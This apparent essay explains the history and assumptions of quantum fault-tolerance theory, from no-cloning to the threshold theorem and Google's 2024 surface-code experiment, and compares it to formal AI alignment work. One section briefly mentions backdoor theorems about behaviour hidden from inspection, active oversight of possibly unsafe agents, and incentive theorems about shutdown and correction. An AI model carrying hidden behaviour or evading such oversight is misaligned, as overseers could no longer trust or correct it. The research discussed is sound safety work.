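# What quantum computing theory before its machines teaches about formal AI alignment results

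## What did theorists prove before the machines existed?

Quantum computers hold information in the quantum states of physical objects, such as single atoms or small superconducting circuits. Most of the central theory of quantum computing dates from 1981 to 1997, when no such computer existed. No processor clearly showed error correction improving as the theory had predicted until 2024.

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Its mathematical branch includes theorems about AI systems more capable than any that existed when they were proved. Nobody can yet compare most of those theorems with the systems they are meant for. Researchers can now make that comparison in quantum computing, so its history is a rough test of how much a proof is worth when it comes decades before the hardware.

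### Qubits, and why nobody can back them up

A bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the basic unit of quantum information, can be in a combination of the two. Preskill (2021), in *Quantum computing 40 years later*, writes its state as

$$|\psi\rangle = a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle, \quad |a|^2 + |b|^2 = 1.$$

The complex numbers $a$ and $b$ are called amplitudes, and nobody can read them directly. Measuring the qubit forces it to become 0, with probability $|a|^2$, or 1, with probability $|b|^2$, and the original combination is lost.

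A quantum program is a sequence of gates, which are elementary operations on one or two qubits, followed by a measurement. Gates act on amplitudes, which can cancel because they can be negative. For example, one gate turns $|0\rangle$ into $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$ and $|1\rangle$ into $(|0\rangle-|1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$. If a qubit starts as $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$, measuring it after this gate gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it starts as $(|0\rangle-|1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, the two contributions to $|0\rangle$ cancel, so the result is always 1. Designers of quantum algorithms arrange many such cancellations to eliminate most wrong answers.

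Qubits can also be entangled, meaning their joint state can't be separated into one state per qubit. In the state $(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, measuring either qubit gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the two results always agree. Because of entanglement, a full description of $n$ qubits takes $2^n$ amplitudes. For 300 qubits that is about $10^{90}$ numbers, and Preskill points out that we couldn't write them all down even if we used every atom in the visible universe.

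Qubits behave this way only while they stay isolated. Stray contact with the surroundings acts as an unwanted measurement. Physicists call the resulting loss of quantum behaviour decoherence. When Preskill wrote in 2021, some trapped-ion qubits stayed coherent for more than a second, and superconducting ones for tens to hundreds of microseconds.

Engineers protect an ordinary computer from errors by saving its state from time to time, or by running several copies and taking a majority vote. Neither method works in its usual form on a quantum computer, because no operation can copy an unknown quantum state. To see why this "no-cloning" theorem holds, suppose a copier works on plain bits, so that it turns $|0\rangle$ plus a blank into $|00\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ plus a blank into $|11\rangle$. Quantum operations act on each term of a combination separately, so the copier turns $a|0\rangle+b|1\rangle$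 plus a blank into $a|00\rangle+b|11\rangle$. This is an entangled state of the two qubits, whereas two real copies would be $(a|0\rangle+b|1\rangle)(a|0\rangle+b|1\rangle)$, which also has terms in $|01\rangle$ and $|10\rangle$. Shor (2022), in *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, recalls that this looked bad for reliability, because if one of five copies of a computation were spoiled, repairing it would mean turning four good copies into five, which is itself copying.

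### From Feynman's talk to a working code

The physicist Richard Feynman proposed a quantum computer at a conference in May 1981. Feynman (1982), in *Simulating Physics with Computers*, argued that an ordinary computer cannot simulate large quantum systems at a reasonable cost, because doubling the size of the system makes the required computer grow exponentially. A machine built from quantum parts might manage it. He left open which quantum systems could simulate which others. He thought the answer was probably simple, he told the audience, but he hadn't worked it out. (Yuri Manin and Paul Benioff had published related ideas in 1980.)

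Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, gave a proper mathematical model of a quantum computer: a finite processor, an unlimited memory of two-state elements, and one fixed quantum rule that drives every step. Deutsch wrote that engineers could in principle build something resembling it. The model does not include hardware faults.

Almost another decade passed before anyone found a use for the machine that people outside the field cared about. In 1993 Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani described a problem on which it would beat an ordinary computer, but the problem was contrived. Daniel Simon then found a cleaner one. A leading conference rejected his paper, although Peter Shor, who was on the committee, argued for it. Shor then adapted Simon's method. In April 1994 he found an efficient quantum algorithm for discrete logarithms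 and, later the same week, one for factoring large numbers, which would break widely used encryption. "Currently, nobody knows how to build a quantum computer," Shor wrote in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, and he named decoherence and imprecise operations as the hardest obstacles. The physicist Rolf Landauer was already emphasizing these obstacles in May 1994. Without error correction, a computation of $N$ steps needs each step to be accurate to about $1/N$, and factoring numbers of cryptographic size takes roughly a billion steps.

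In 1995, Shor found a way around the ban on copying that starts from the same kind of state the failed copier produces. In $a|000\rangle+b|111\rangle$, three qubits jointly hold the information of one qubit. None of them is a copy of the original, but checking whether they agree shows which one has flipped without revealing anything about $a$ or $b$. This code repairs flips but makes another kind of error, a change in the sign between the two terms, three times as likely. Shor combined it with a matching code that repairs sign errors to get a nine-qubit code that handles both. He and Andrew Steane then independently found a seven-qubit code, and two groups found a five-qubit code by computer search.

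An error-correcting code is not enough by itself, because the correction step also runs on faulty gates. In 1996 Shor showed how to compute on encoded qubits without decoding them. With gates that fail at rate $\epsilon$, his construction could run for about $e^{c\sqrt[4]{1/\epsilon}}$ gates, where $c$ is a constant. A longer program would need better hardware. By the end of that year several groups had removed this limit with the threshold theorem. If the error rate is below some fixed value and the errors are not too strongly correlated, a noisy machine can reliably run a computation of any length with modest overhead. Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or proved the theorem, as did Emanuel Knill, Raymond Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek. Alexei Kitaev reached fault tolerance by a different route. Preskill counts two and a half years from the factoring algorithm to this point.

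Preskill said in a December 2025 keynote, published by Quantum Frontiers as *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025), that error correction was for decades "a playground for theorists". *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reported the first clear result below the threshold, nearly 28 years after the theorem and 43 years after Feynman's talk. The experiment used the surface code, which lays qubits out on a flat grid where only neighbours interact, and each step up in the size of the code cut the error rate by slightly more than half.

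Even so, the Google group built only a memory. It preserved a single logical qubit, which is encoded across many physical qubits, and ran no algorithm on it. At the end of 2025, Preskill estimated that existing machines could run thousands of two-qubit gates, while a wide range of applications would need billions or trillions. Nobody could yet run Shor's algorithm on numbers that are hard to factor on ordinary computers.

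### What a proof leaves open

A theorem's premises are the conditions that its proof assumes but does not establish. In the theory of fault tolerance, the most important premise is the noise model, a mathematical description of which errors occur, how often, and how they depend on one another. Many premises are idealizations, simplifications that theorists know to be false in detail but adopt because the mathematics would otherwise be too difficult. Two examples are Deutsch's faultless machine and independent noise, in which an error in one place or moment makes no other error more likely.

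Anyone who wants to rely on such a theorem therefore has to ask whether the proof is valid, whether its premises are true of the device, and whether its numbers are right. Mathematicians can settle the first question without hardware, but the second requires measurements on a real device. The numbers, such as a threshold value or the required qubit count, can be far off even when the proof is valid and the premises are true.

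The proof behind Shor's 1996 construction is sound but rests on a bad premise. It needs an error rate that falls as the program gets longer, but lengthening a program does not make its gates more accurate. Aharonov and Ben-Or call this requirement "physically unreasonable" in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate*.

Their own theorem drops that premise but makes another. In the preliminary version of *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error*, Aharonov and Ben-Or assume that every qubit and every gate suffers a fault with probability $\eta$ at each time step, independently of the rest, and they say that the scheme relies heavily on this. The result also holds under a weaker condition: for any $k$ chosen places in the computation, the chance of faults in all of them is at most $\eta^k$, even if an adversary chooses what the faults do. Mild correlations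 satisfy that bound, but a single event that damages many qubits may not. Suppose something strikes the same thirty qubits once in a billion steps. To keep $10^{-9}$ below $\eta^{30}$, $\eta$ would have to be about one half, which is far too high for the scheme to work. The proof would still be valid, but it would not help the people running that machine.

Estimates of the error rate a quantum computer can tolerate have risen substantially. Aharonov and Ben-Or put their threshold at about $10^{-6}$, or one fault in a million operations. According to Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Computers Cross Critical Error Threshold* (2024), researchers working with early codes calculated a threshold of 0.01%, and in 2006 two theorists raised it to around 1% with an optimized surface code. A later paper, *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010), gives roughly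 0.75%. Aharonov and Ben-Or's figure was a lower bound for the codes they had, and they said they hoped others would find better ones. A reader in 1996 who took it as a forecast of how good the hardware had to be would have been too strict by a factor of about ten thousand. Estimates of the machine's size have also improved. Preskill's keynote credits Craig Gidney with reducing the estimated number of physical qubits needed for a code-breaking computation from 20 million to below one million. Both changes made the engineers' task easier, but the threshold theorem did not guarantee that they would.

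### The same position in AI alignment

Pre-empirical alignment theory is formal work on how advanced AI systems will behave, or how people can oversee them, done before anyone has such systems to test. A formal alignment result is a theorem of this sort, proved from stated premises. Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research*, divide alignment strategies into incentive design, where people verify in advance that an agent's design gives it reason to behave well, and active oversight, where they monitor an agent that may or may not be safe and intervene when something looks wrong. The formal work covers both, and its main kinds are these:

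- Incentive theorems are about what a goal-directed agent would do when it could be switched off, corrected or given more power.
- Work on debate and interactive proofs asks when a weak but honest judge can get the truth out of a much stronger system.
- Redundancy arguments concern how far several imperfect checks add up to a reliable one.
- Backdoor theorems use assumptions from cryptography to show that someone can hide behaviour in a model where no feasible inspection would find it.
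- Generalization theorems would constrain what a model does on inputs unlike its training data, and few useful ones exist.

In AI alignment, too, there are open questions about whether proofs are valid and whether their premises hold. Aaronson (2025), in *Theory and AI Alignment*, reports that other researchers have found technical problems in an important 2022 backdoor paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, and thinks more work is needed to clear this up. He also worries about the premises of debate. The famous theorems behind it start from a precise mathematical statement for the judge to check, but nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice" as one, and he suspects that doing so is most of the problem.

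Several researchers, including Scott Aaronson, have worked in both fields. Aaronson studied the power and limits of quantum computers for about 25 years before taking leave to join OpenAI in 2022, and he now runs a group on theory and alignment at the University of Texas at Austin. His former student Paul Christiano had moved to AI safety before him. According to Aaronson's June 2022 blog post *OpenAI!*, Christiano wrote a paper on quantum money with him as an undergraduate and did a doctorate in quantum computing under Vazirani, then left the field, helped start OpenAI's safety group and founded the Alignment Research Center. Aaronson gives him much of the credit for bringing ideas from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, into AI safety, through the work on debate among other things. Nielsen worked on quantum computing at Los Alamos in the late 1990s and now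 writes about AI risk, though not about formal alignment results (*Which Future?*, 2026).

None of the three, nor anyone else, seems to have compared the two bodies of theory at length. Sevilla and Moreno's title comes closest, but they ask whether quantum computers will matter to alignment research, and mostly answer no. Aaronson gives the comparison one line in his 2022 post, where he writes that the mathematical theory Christiano and others had begun was at a "ridiculously primitive stage", like quantum computing theory in 1992. Taken literally, that is a modest comparison, because in 1992 there was no factoring algorithm, quantum error-correcting code or threshold theorem. Any closer parallel between a particular quantum theorem and a particular alignment theorem is an inference from the two literatures, not a claim found in either, unless a named author draws it.

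## How does the threshold theorem work, and what does it assume?

Every plan for a large quantum computer relies on the threshold theorem. According to IBM's online course lesson *Threshold theorem*, it would be hard to see how anyone could build such a computer if the theorem were false. The proof begins with an idea much older than quantum computing, which is to store the same information several times and correct errors by majority vote.

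### Three bits and a majority vote

A repetition code stores one ordinary bit as three: 000 for 0 and 111 for 1. Suppose each of the three flips with probability $p$, independently of the others. Whoever reads the bits back takes a majority vote, which goes wrong only if at least two have flipped. The probability of that is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3p^2.$$

At $p = 1\%$ the vote fails about 0.03% of the time, roughly 33 times less often than a single bit. If $p$ is above one half, the code makes errors more likely. The benefit comes entirely from the failure rate scaling with $p^2$, which depends on the bits failing independently. If whatever flips one bit usually flips its neighbour too, the failure rate returns to roughly $p$ and the extra bits don't help.

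### Finding errors without reading the data

The quantum counterpart is $a|000\rangle+b|111\rangle$, a state Shor used in 1995. A machine checks whether qubits 1 and 2 agree and whether qubits 2 and 3 agree, without reading the individual qubits. In the undamaged state both pairs agree in both terms, so the results don't depend on $a$ or $b$.

If qubit 1 flips, the state becomes $a|100\rangle+b|011\rangle$. The first pair disagrees and the second pair agrees, again in both terms, and that pattern points to qubit 1. If qubit 2 flips, both pairs disagree. If qubit 3 flips, only the second pair disagrees. To make these parity checks, the machine lets the data qubits interact with a spare qubit, called an ancilla, and measures only the ancilla. The list of results is called the syndrome. A program on an ordinary computer, the decoder, works out from the syndrome what to repair.

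Qubits can also go wrong by degrees. A gate that is slightly too strong turns a qubit a little too far, and it seems that no list of yes-or-no answers could correct that. Suppose such a gate turns qubit 1 by a small angle $\theta$. The state becomes

$$\cos\theta\,\big(a|000\rangle+b|111\rangle\big) - i\sin\theta\,\big(a|100\rangle+b|011\rangle\big),$$

which combines "nothing happened" with "qubit 1 flipped". The parity checks force a choice between the two. With probability $\cos^2\theta$ they report agreement, and the small rotation is gone. With probability $\sin^2\theta$, about 1% for an angle of 0.1 radians, they report a flip of qubit 1, and by then the qubit really has flipped completely, so one ordinary correction repairs it.

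The same thing happens with any damage to a single qubit, because all such damage is a combination of four possibilities: no change, a flip, a change of sign, or both. In *Quantum accuracy threshold for concatenated distance-3 codes*, Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill describe the check measurement as projecting an arbitrary error onto one of these four. A code that can repair flips and sign changes can therefore repair any damage to a single qubit.

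### Codes inside codes

The checks themselves run on faulty gates, and gates can spread damage. If a flipped qubit controls a two-qubit gate, the other qubit may flip as well. So one fault (an operation that goes wrong) can produce two errors (damaged qubits) in the same code block, which is more than a simple code can repair.

Designers prevent this by letting each qubit in one block interact only with the corresponding qubit in another, so a single fault damages at most one qubit per block. Ancillas need similar care. *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (Spencer, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes Shor's scheme, in which the machine prepares several ancillas in a shared entangled state, tests that state before it touches the data, and discards it if it fails.

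With these precautions, an engineer can replace each gate of a program with a gadget, a small circuit that performs the gate on encoded data and then corrects errors. If the code can repair any one error, as the seven-qubit code can, a gadget fails only if at least two faults occur in it. A gadget contains a fixed number of pairs of places where faults could occur, so its probability of failure is at most about $Cp^2$ for some constant $C$. The constant depends on the code and the gadgets but not on the length of the program. If $p$ is below the threshold, $1/C$, then $Cp^2$ is less than $p$, and the gadget fails less often than the gate it replaces.

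One round of encoding may not help enough. But the encoded program is itself just a quantum program, with an error rate of $Cp^2$ in place of $p$, so the engineer can encode it again, replacing every gate inside every gadget with a gadget of its own:

$$p \;\to\; Cp^2 \;\to\; C(Cp^2)^2 = C^3p^4 \;\to\; \cdots \;\to\; \frac{(Cp)^{2^k}}{C} \quad\text{after } k \text{ levels}.$$

The exponent doubles at every level, so below the threshold errors fall doubly exponentially. If $C = 10{,}000$, the threshold is $10^{-4}$. For gates that fail once in 100,000 operations, successive levels reduce the error rate from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$, $10^{-8}$, $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-20}$. Gates that fail twice in 10,000 operations are above the threshold, and the same procedure raises their error rate from 0.02% to 0.04%, 0.16% and 2.6%.

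Adding levels reduces the error rate much faster than it increases the number of qubits. With the seven-qubit code, each level multiplies the number of data qubits by seven. In the example above, a program of a million gates that may fail 1% of the time needs an error rate of $10^{-8}$ per gate, which takes two levels and 49 data qubits per logical qubit. A program ten thousand times longer needs $10^{-12}$, which takes three levels and 343 data qubits per logical qubit. In general, for a program of $N$ gates and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the number of qubits per logical qubit grows as a fixed power of $\log(N/\delta)$, about 2.8 for this code, which theorists call polylogarithmic overhead.

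This argument is the main idea of the theorem, but it isn't yet a proof. One difficulty, which IBM's lesson mentions but doesn't address, is that the errors left over after one level need not be independent even if the physical faults were. Another is that a gadget with a single fault may still fail if an error arrives from the gadget before it. Aharonov and Ben-Or avoided this by using codes that repair at least two errors. Knill, Laflamme and Zurek used codes that repair only one, which need smaller gadgets, but stated the key criterion without proving it. Aliferis and colleagues published the missing proof in 2006. They treated each gadget and the error-correction steps immediately before it as a single unit, and showed that a unit containing at most one fault always works correctly.

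They also had a computer count the harmful pairs of faults, and used the count to prove that the threshold is at least $2.73\times10^{-5}$, or one fault in about 37,000 operations. No one had proved a higher bound at the time. Yet Knill had already found numerical evidence for a threshold near 3%, roughly a thousand times higher. Spencer and colleagues note that proven thresholds are typically lower than simulated ones.

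### The law for surface codes

Nested codes are convenient for proofs, but most engineers who work on superconducting machines prefer the surface code, which they strengthen by laying out a larger grid. The measure of its strength is the code distance $d$, the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the logical qubit undetected. A code of distance $d$ can repair any $(d-1)/2$ errors, so it takes at least $(d+1)/2$ to defeat it. The three-bit code has distance 3 and fails after two errors, hence its $p^2$. For a surface code the same reasoning gives

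$$p_L \approx A\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{th}}}\right)^{(d+1)/2},$$

where $p_L$ is the logical error rate, $p_{\text{th}}$ is the threshold and $A$ is a constant, often near 0.1. Raising $d$ by two adds one to the exponent, which divides the logical error rate by $p_{\text{th}}/p$. Experimenters call this ratio the suppression factor, $\Lambda$, and in Google's 2024 experiment it was slightly above two. Below the threshold $\Lambda$ is greater than one and larger codes are better. Above the threshold they are worse.

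A surface code of distance $d$ in its usual layout needs $2d^2-1$ physical qubits, counting data and ancilla qubits. Each extra factor of $\Lambda$ in reliability requires increasing the distance by two, so the overhead is again polylogarithmic and grows as the square of the logarithm of the reliability.

The formula is an approximation, but theorists have proved a similar bound. Spencer and colleagues present a theorem for codes in which each check involves only a few qubits and each qubit only a few checks, such as the surface code. Below a threshold $p_0$, the logical error rate of a code with $n$ qubits is at most of order $n(p/p_0)^{d/2}$. The simplest version of the proof assumes perfect checks and a decoder that always picks the smallest set of errors consistent with the syndrome. If that choice is wrong, some connected cluster of at least $d$ qubits must have faults on at least half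 of its qubits. The number of possible clusters grows exponentially with their size, but the probability that half of a given cluster is faulty falls exponentially, and at a faster rate when $p$ is small enough.

This proof assumes only that, for any $k$ chosen places, the probability that all of them have faults is at most $p^k$. This condition is weaker than independence, and Aharonov and Ben-Or also allowed it.

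### The premises, and which of them are necessary

Behind the theorem and the surface-code law there are five main premises:

- The error rate per operation stays below the threshold however large the machine becomes. In the formulas $p$ is a constant, but on a real chip, extra qubits and wiring can make every gate worse.
- Errors are not too strongly correlated across qubits or over time.
- The machine can operate on many qubits in parallel.
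- It has a steady supply of fresh ancillas, meaning qubits reset to a known state with reasonable accuracy.
- An ordinary computer decodes the syndromes correctly, and quickly enough to keep up.

The early proofs also let any two qubits interact, however far apart they were. The surface code needs only neighbouring ones to.

Theorists have proved that two of these assumptions, parallel operation and fresh ancillas, are necessary. Parallel operation is needed because idle qubits still suffer errors. If a machine could repair only one block at a time, each block would wait longer as the machine grew, and in a large enough machine errors would accumulate faster than the machine could correct them. Fresh ancillas are needed because error correction moves disorder from the data into the ancillas rather than destroying it, and a used ancilla has to be reset before it can take any more.

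A noisy quantum computer that cannot reset its qubits can do no more than a computation whose number of steps grows as the logarithm of the number of qubits. For a million qubits, that is some modest multiple of twenty steps. Aharonov, Ben-Or, Impagliazzo and Nisan proved this in 1996, and Kalai (2026) summarizes the result in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States*.

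Neither requirement is unique to quantum machines, as the theorist Dave Bacon points out in his blog post *What Are the Assumptions of Classical Fault-Tolerance?* Ordinary computers also have to get rid of disorder, which they do by giving off heat. Preskill similarly argues that if nature prevented people from preparing fresh qubits, ordinary computing would be in trouble too. In the comments under Bacon's post, the mathematician Gil Kalai, a prominent sceptic about quantum computing, noted that even a quantum computer restricted to logarithmically many steps, as in the 1996 limit, could factor large numbers efficiently with the help of a perfect ordinary computer.

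The limits on noise are harder to specify. Some limit is clearly necessary, since no code works if every qubit is scrambled at every step, but nobody has found a simple condition that separates the noise a computer can tolerate from the noise it can't. Bacon's version of the premise is that the noise should be "not too ridiculous". Theorists have found sufficient conditions, so the machine can work if the noise meets one of them, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it can work if the noise meets none.

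Decoding gets the least attention in the proofs. Aliferis and colleagues assume that it is reliable. In practice it must also be fast, because a superconducting processor can produce a new syndrome roughly every microsecond, and some gates have to wait until the decoder has processed the earlier syndromes. If the decoder is slow, a backlog builds up and the data qubits keep decaying while they wait. Unlike most of the other premises, this one concerns ordinary electronics, so engineers could work on it long before they had good qubits.

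### How much correlation the proofs allow

Spencer and colleagues sort the noise models in threshold proofs into three kinds. Stochastic models give each set of faults a probability, and the proofs count the harmful sets. In coherent models, errors can interfere and the environment can retain a memory of earlier interactions, so the proofs must bound amplitudes. Adversarial models let an opponent choose what each faulty operation does, within limits on strength and location, and the proofs bound the worst outcome. Theorists have found thresholds in all three settings, though the proven values for coherent and adversarial noise are generally lower than those from simulations of random errors.

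In the full version of their paper, from 1999, Aharonov and Ben-Or had already extended the theorem beyond independent errors to errors whose correlations decay exponentially. But a real qubit's environment, which physicists call the bath, is also a quantum system. An interaction with one qubit can leave a change in the bath that later affects another qubit. In 2002 Robert Alicki and colleagues argued that a bath with a long memory might make fault tolerance impossible.

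Terhal and Burkard replied in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation For Local Non-Markovian Noise* with a proof that covers baths with unlimited memory. They assumed that each qubit has its own bath and that two baths interact only while their qubits do. They could relax the first assumption slightly to let a small cluster of qubits, such as a few ions in one trap, share a bath. They left open whether the theorem still holds if the whole computer shares one.

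Terhal and Burkard also required the strength of the coupling between qubit and bath, multiplied by the duration of a gate, to be below about $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$. Alicki, in *Comments on "Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation for Local Non-Markovian Noise"*, objected that this quantity, though it looks like the old threshold, is an amplitude. Probabilities are the squares of amplitudes, so the condition requires an error probability between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-12}$ per gate. Spencer and colleagues put today's physical error rates at around $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$, so no existing device comes close to meeting the condition as stated. Terhal and Burkard themselves thought their analysis was too coarse to give much information about the true value of the threshold.

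Amplitudes cause this trouble because they can add up. Suppose a gadget can fail in a hundred ways, each with amplitude 0.001. If all hundred have the same phase, the amplitudes add to 0.1 and the probability of failure is 1%. If their phases are random, the probabilities add instead, to only 0.01%. Aliferis and colleagues thought it would take "a highly implausible conspiracy" for all the phases to match, but a rigorous proof has to cover that case unless the premises exclude it.

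The same paper's most general theorem removes the restriction on baths, so all the gates may share one bath, and the bath may do anything internally. The theorem still requires that noise affect two data qubits jointly only while the program is making those two interact. The coupling must also still be weak, and the limit is again on an amplitude.

Real qubits also disturb one another when no gate is running, and Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill, in *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with long-range correlated noise*, extended the theorem to that case. Every pair of qubits may interact, at any distance and all the time, so long as the combined strength of each qubit's interactions with all the others stays below a constant, however large the machine grows. The interactions must therefore weaken fast enough with distance. Novais, Mucciolo and Baranger (2007), in *Hamiltonian Formulation of Quantum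 Error Correction and Correlated Noise*, state that in a machine of $D$ dimensions the interaction has to fall off faster than $1/r^D$, where $r$ is the distance between the qubits. On a flat chip, the interaction energy must fall off faster than $1/r^2$. The energy between two small magnets meets this condition because it falls off as $1/r^3$.

The most general of these results comes from Preskill (2012), in *Sufficient condition on noise correlations for scalable quantum computing*, who allowed noise that acts on any number of qubits at once. For each $k$, add up the strengths of all the noise terms that act jointly on a given qubit and $k-1$ others, and multiply by the gate time. In simplified form, the theorem holds if the result is always below about

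$$\alpha^k, \qquad \alpha \approx 10^{-5}.$$

That allows about $10^{-10}$ for noise on pairs and $10^{-15}$ for noise on triples. For noise that acts on thirty qubits together, the limit is around $10^{-150}$, so in practice it must never happen. Preskill still assumes fresh ancillas, and noise that weakens rapidly with both distance and the number of qubits involved. He calls the numerical limit "probably much too pessimistic", and stresses that his condition is sufficient but not necessary.

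By 2012 theorists had replaced independence with much weaker premises. The bath could have a perfect memory, all the qubits could share it, and distant qubits could disturb one another. Every proof still assumed some limit on collective events, though, and other work suggested that this was not only because theorists hadn't found a better proof. Ben-Aroya and Ta-Shma showed that no code can perfectly correct conditional errors, in which the damage to one qubit depends on the state of others (surveyed in Staudt, 2011, *The Role of Correlated Noise in Quantum Computing*).

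Correlations that stay within these limits can still mean that better hardware is needed. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *An exact Error Threshold of Surface Code under Correlated Nearest-Neighbor Errors*, studied a surface code in which single qubits and neighbouring pairs suffer errors at the same rate. They calculated that the best possible decoder would tolerate a rate of 3%. A standard decoder tolerated 2.4% when it took the paired errors into account, and 1.8% when it treated every error as independent. (Their model leaves out faults in the checks, so these figures are not comparable with the usual estimates of around 1%.) The decoder that wrongly assumed independence still had a threshold, though it fell about two fifths short of the best achievable one, and designers could recover part of the loss by measuring the correlations and adjusting the software.

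Long-range correlations do more damage. *Surface Code Threshold in the Presence of Correlated Errors* (Novais and Mucciolo, 2012) models a surface code whose qubits influence one another through a shared bath. In this simplified model, the coupling strength the code can tolerate is inversely proportional to the number of other qubits each qubit interacts with. If every qubit interacts with every other, there is no threshold. The calculation covers a single round of correction and assumes that the bath resets afterwards, so it leaves out any harm from the bath's memory.

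### A floor under the error rate

Suppose a machine's everyday errors are independent and occur at a tenth of the threshold rate. With $A = 0.1$, the surface-code law gives a logical error rate of $10^{-5}$ per cycle of correction at distance 7, $10^{-9}$ at distance 15 and $10^{-14}$ at distance 25. Now suppose each cycle also has a one in ten billion chance of a burst that damages too many qubits at once for any code on the chip to survive. A particle strike or a fault in shared control electronics might cause such a burst. If a cycle takes a microsecond, bursts occur a little less than three hours apart on average.

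| Code distance | Physical qubits | Logical error rate from the law | Logical error rate with bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97 | $10^{-5}$ | $1.00001\times10^{-5}$ |
| 15 | 449 | $10^{-9}$ | $1.1\times10^{-9}$ |
| 17 | 577 | $10^{-10}$ | $2\times10^{-10}$ |
| 19 | 721 | $10^{-11}$ | $1.1\times10^{-10}$ |
| 25 | 1,249 | $10^{-14}$ | $1.0001\times10^{-10}$ |

The machine follows the law closely up to about distance 17. Beyond that it reaches an error floor, a logical error rate below which enlarging the code no longer helps. Going from distance 17 to distance 25 more than doubles the number of qubits. Under the law, this should make the logical qubit ten thousand times more reliable, but here it makes the qubit only twice as reliable. Better gates don't lower the floor either. Halving the physical error rate at distance 17 would cut the everyday contribution to about $2\times10^{-13}$ but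 leave the total near $10^{-10}$. To lower the floor, engineers have to make the bursts rarer or stop them from spreading.

The floor also limits how long a program can run. A computation of a billion cycles, about the number needed to factor a number of cryptographic size, would have about a one in ten chance of encountering a burst. A computation of a trillion cycles would encounter about a hundred bursts, so it would almost certainly fail. Arbitrarily long computation is no longer guaranteed, even though the everyday error rate is a tenth of the threshold. As the code grows, $p^k$ shrinks towards zero while the probability of a burst stays at $10^{-10}$, so no single $p$ below the threshold satisfies the $p^k$ condition for codes of every size.

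Small experiments would give little warning of this. Bursts cause only one in 100,000 logical failures at distance 7 and one in 1,000 at distance 11. A team that built codes of distance 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 would measure a suppression factor of ten at every step, as the law predicts, and would see no sign in those error rates that the improvement stops a few steps later.

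## Which predictions did the machines confirm?

The surface-code law predicts the same suppression factor, Λ, at every step up in code distance. To check this, experimenters need codes of at least three sizes and hardware below the threshold. Google's 2024 paper *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* reports an experiment that had both.

### One logical qubit from 101 physical ones

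The team's main chip had 105 superconducting qubits. The largest code, at distance 7, used 101 of them: 49 data qubits, 48 ancillas for the parity checks, and 4 extra qubits to handle leakage, in which a qubit leaves the two states that stand for 0 and 1. The team also ran distance-5 codes in four places on the chip and distance-3 codes in nine, and averaged the results for each size. Qubits on one chip vary in quality, so a comparison with a single small code might have reflected the quality of the qubits it used more than the effect of size.

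In each run, the team prepared a known logical state, repeated the parity checks for up to 250 cycles of 1.1 microseconds each, and then measured all the data qubits. A run failed if the decoder's corrected answer differed from the prepared state. Some runs tested protection against flips and others against sign changes.

The distance-7 code had an error rate of 0.143% ± 0.003% per cycle, and Λ was 2.14 ± 0.02. The logical qubit had a lifetime of 291 microseconds, 2.4 times the 119 microseconds of its best physical qubit. The median physical qubit lasted 85 microseconds.

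The experiments also tested two of the theorem's premises, one of which is fast decoding. On a second chip, with 72 qubits, a decoder kept up with a distance-5 code for a million cycles. Decoding at that speed was somewhat less accurate, with a logical error rate of 0.35% per cycle, compared with 0.27% when a slower decoder processed the same data afterwards.

The other premise is that the physical error rate does not rise as the machine grows. On the larger chip, the parity checks detected an error 7.7% of the time at distance 3, 8.5% at distance 5 and 8.7% at distance 7. The team attributes the increase to the codes' small size and to stray couplings between qubits. It expects the rate to level off on larger chips, but three small codes are not enough to confirm that.

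### How closely the law fitted

To find the threshold, the team deliberately added small rotation errors to the qubits and gradually made them stronger. They used the share of parity checks that detected an error as a measure of the total physical error rate. The logical error curves for distances 3, 5 and 7 crossed when that share was near 20%. Larger codes had lower logical error rates below the crossing and higher ones above it, as the theory predicts. Without the added errors, the share was about 8.7%, a factor of 2.3 below the crossing. Under the law, this ratio should equal Λ, and the measured Λ of 2.14 is close to it.

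The steepness of the curves matched the law less well. The measured exponents were about 80% of the predicted $(d+1)/2$. At distance 7, that is about 3.2 instead of 4, so halving the physical error rate would reduce the logical error rate by a factor of about 9, not 16. The team suspects that extra correlation between errors is the cause.

The shortfall matters more for larger codes. The team estimates that reaching a logical error rate of one in a million would take a distance-27 code with 1,457 physical qubits. It also estimates that halving the physical error rate would cut that code's logical error rate by four orders of magnitude, which assumes the ideal exponent of 14. If the exponent were still only 80% of the ideal at that size, the reduction would be about 2,400-fold.

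A simpler code came closer to the law. The team also ran repetition codes, which protect against flips or sign changes but not both. At distance 15, halving the share of checks that reported an error cut the logical error rate by a factor of 250, and the law predicts $2^8 = 256$. (At still larger distances these codes reached an error floor.)

The team also measured how often each kind of component failed and used those rates to simulate the whole code. The simulation gave Λ = 2.25, while the experiment gave 2.04 with the same decoder. The headline figure of 2.14 came from a neural network, which is a more accurate decoder. A similar model of the 72-qubit chip included leakage and some stray interactions but still overpredicted Λ by 20%, so it was evidently missing some source of error.

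These errors are modest in engineering terms. Over the ten steps from distance 7 to distance 27, the difference between 2.25 and 2.04 compounds to a factor of about 2.7 in the logical error rate, which one or two further steps in distance would offset. Both simulations were too optimistic, though, and because they were built from known faults, they left out any unknown ones.

### Ions, gates and nested codes

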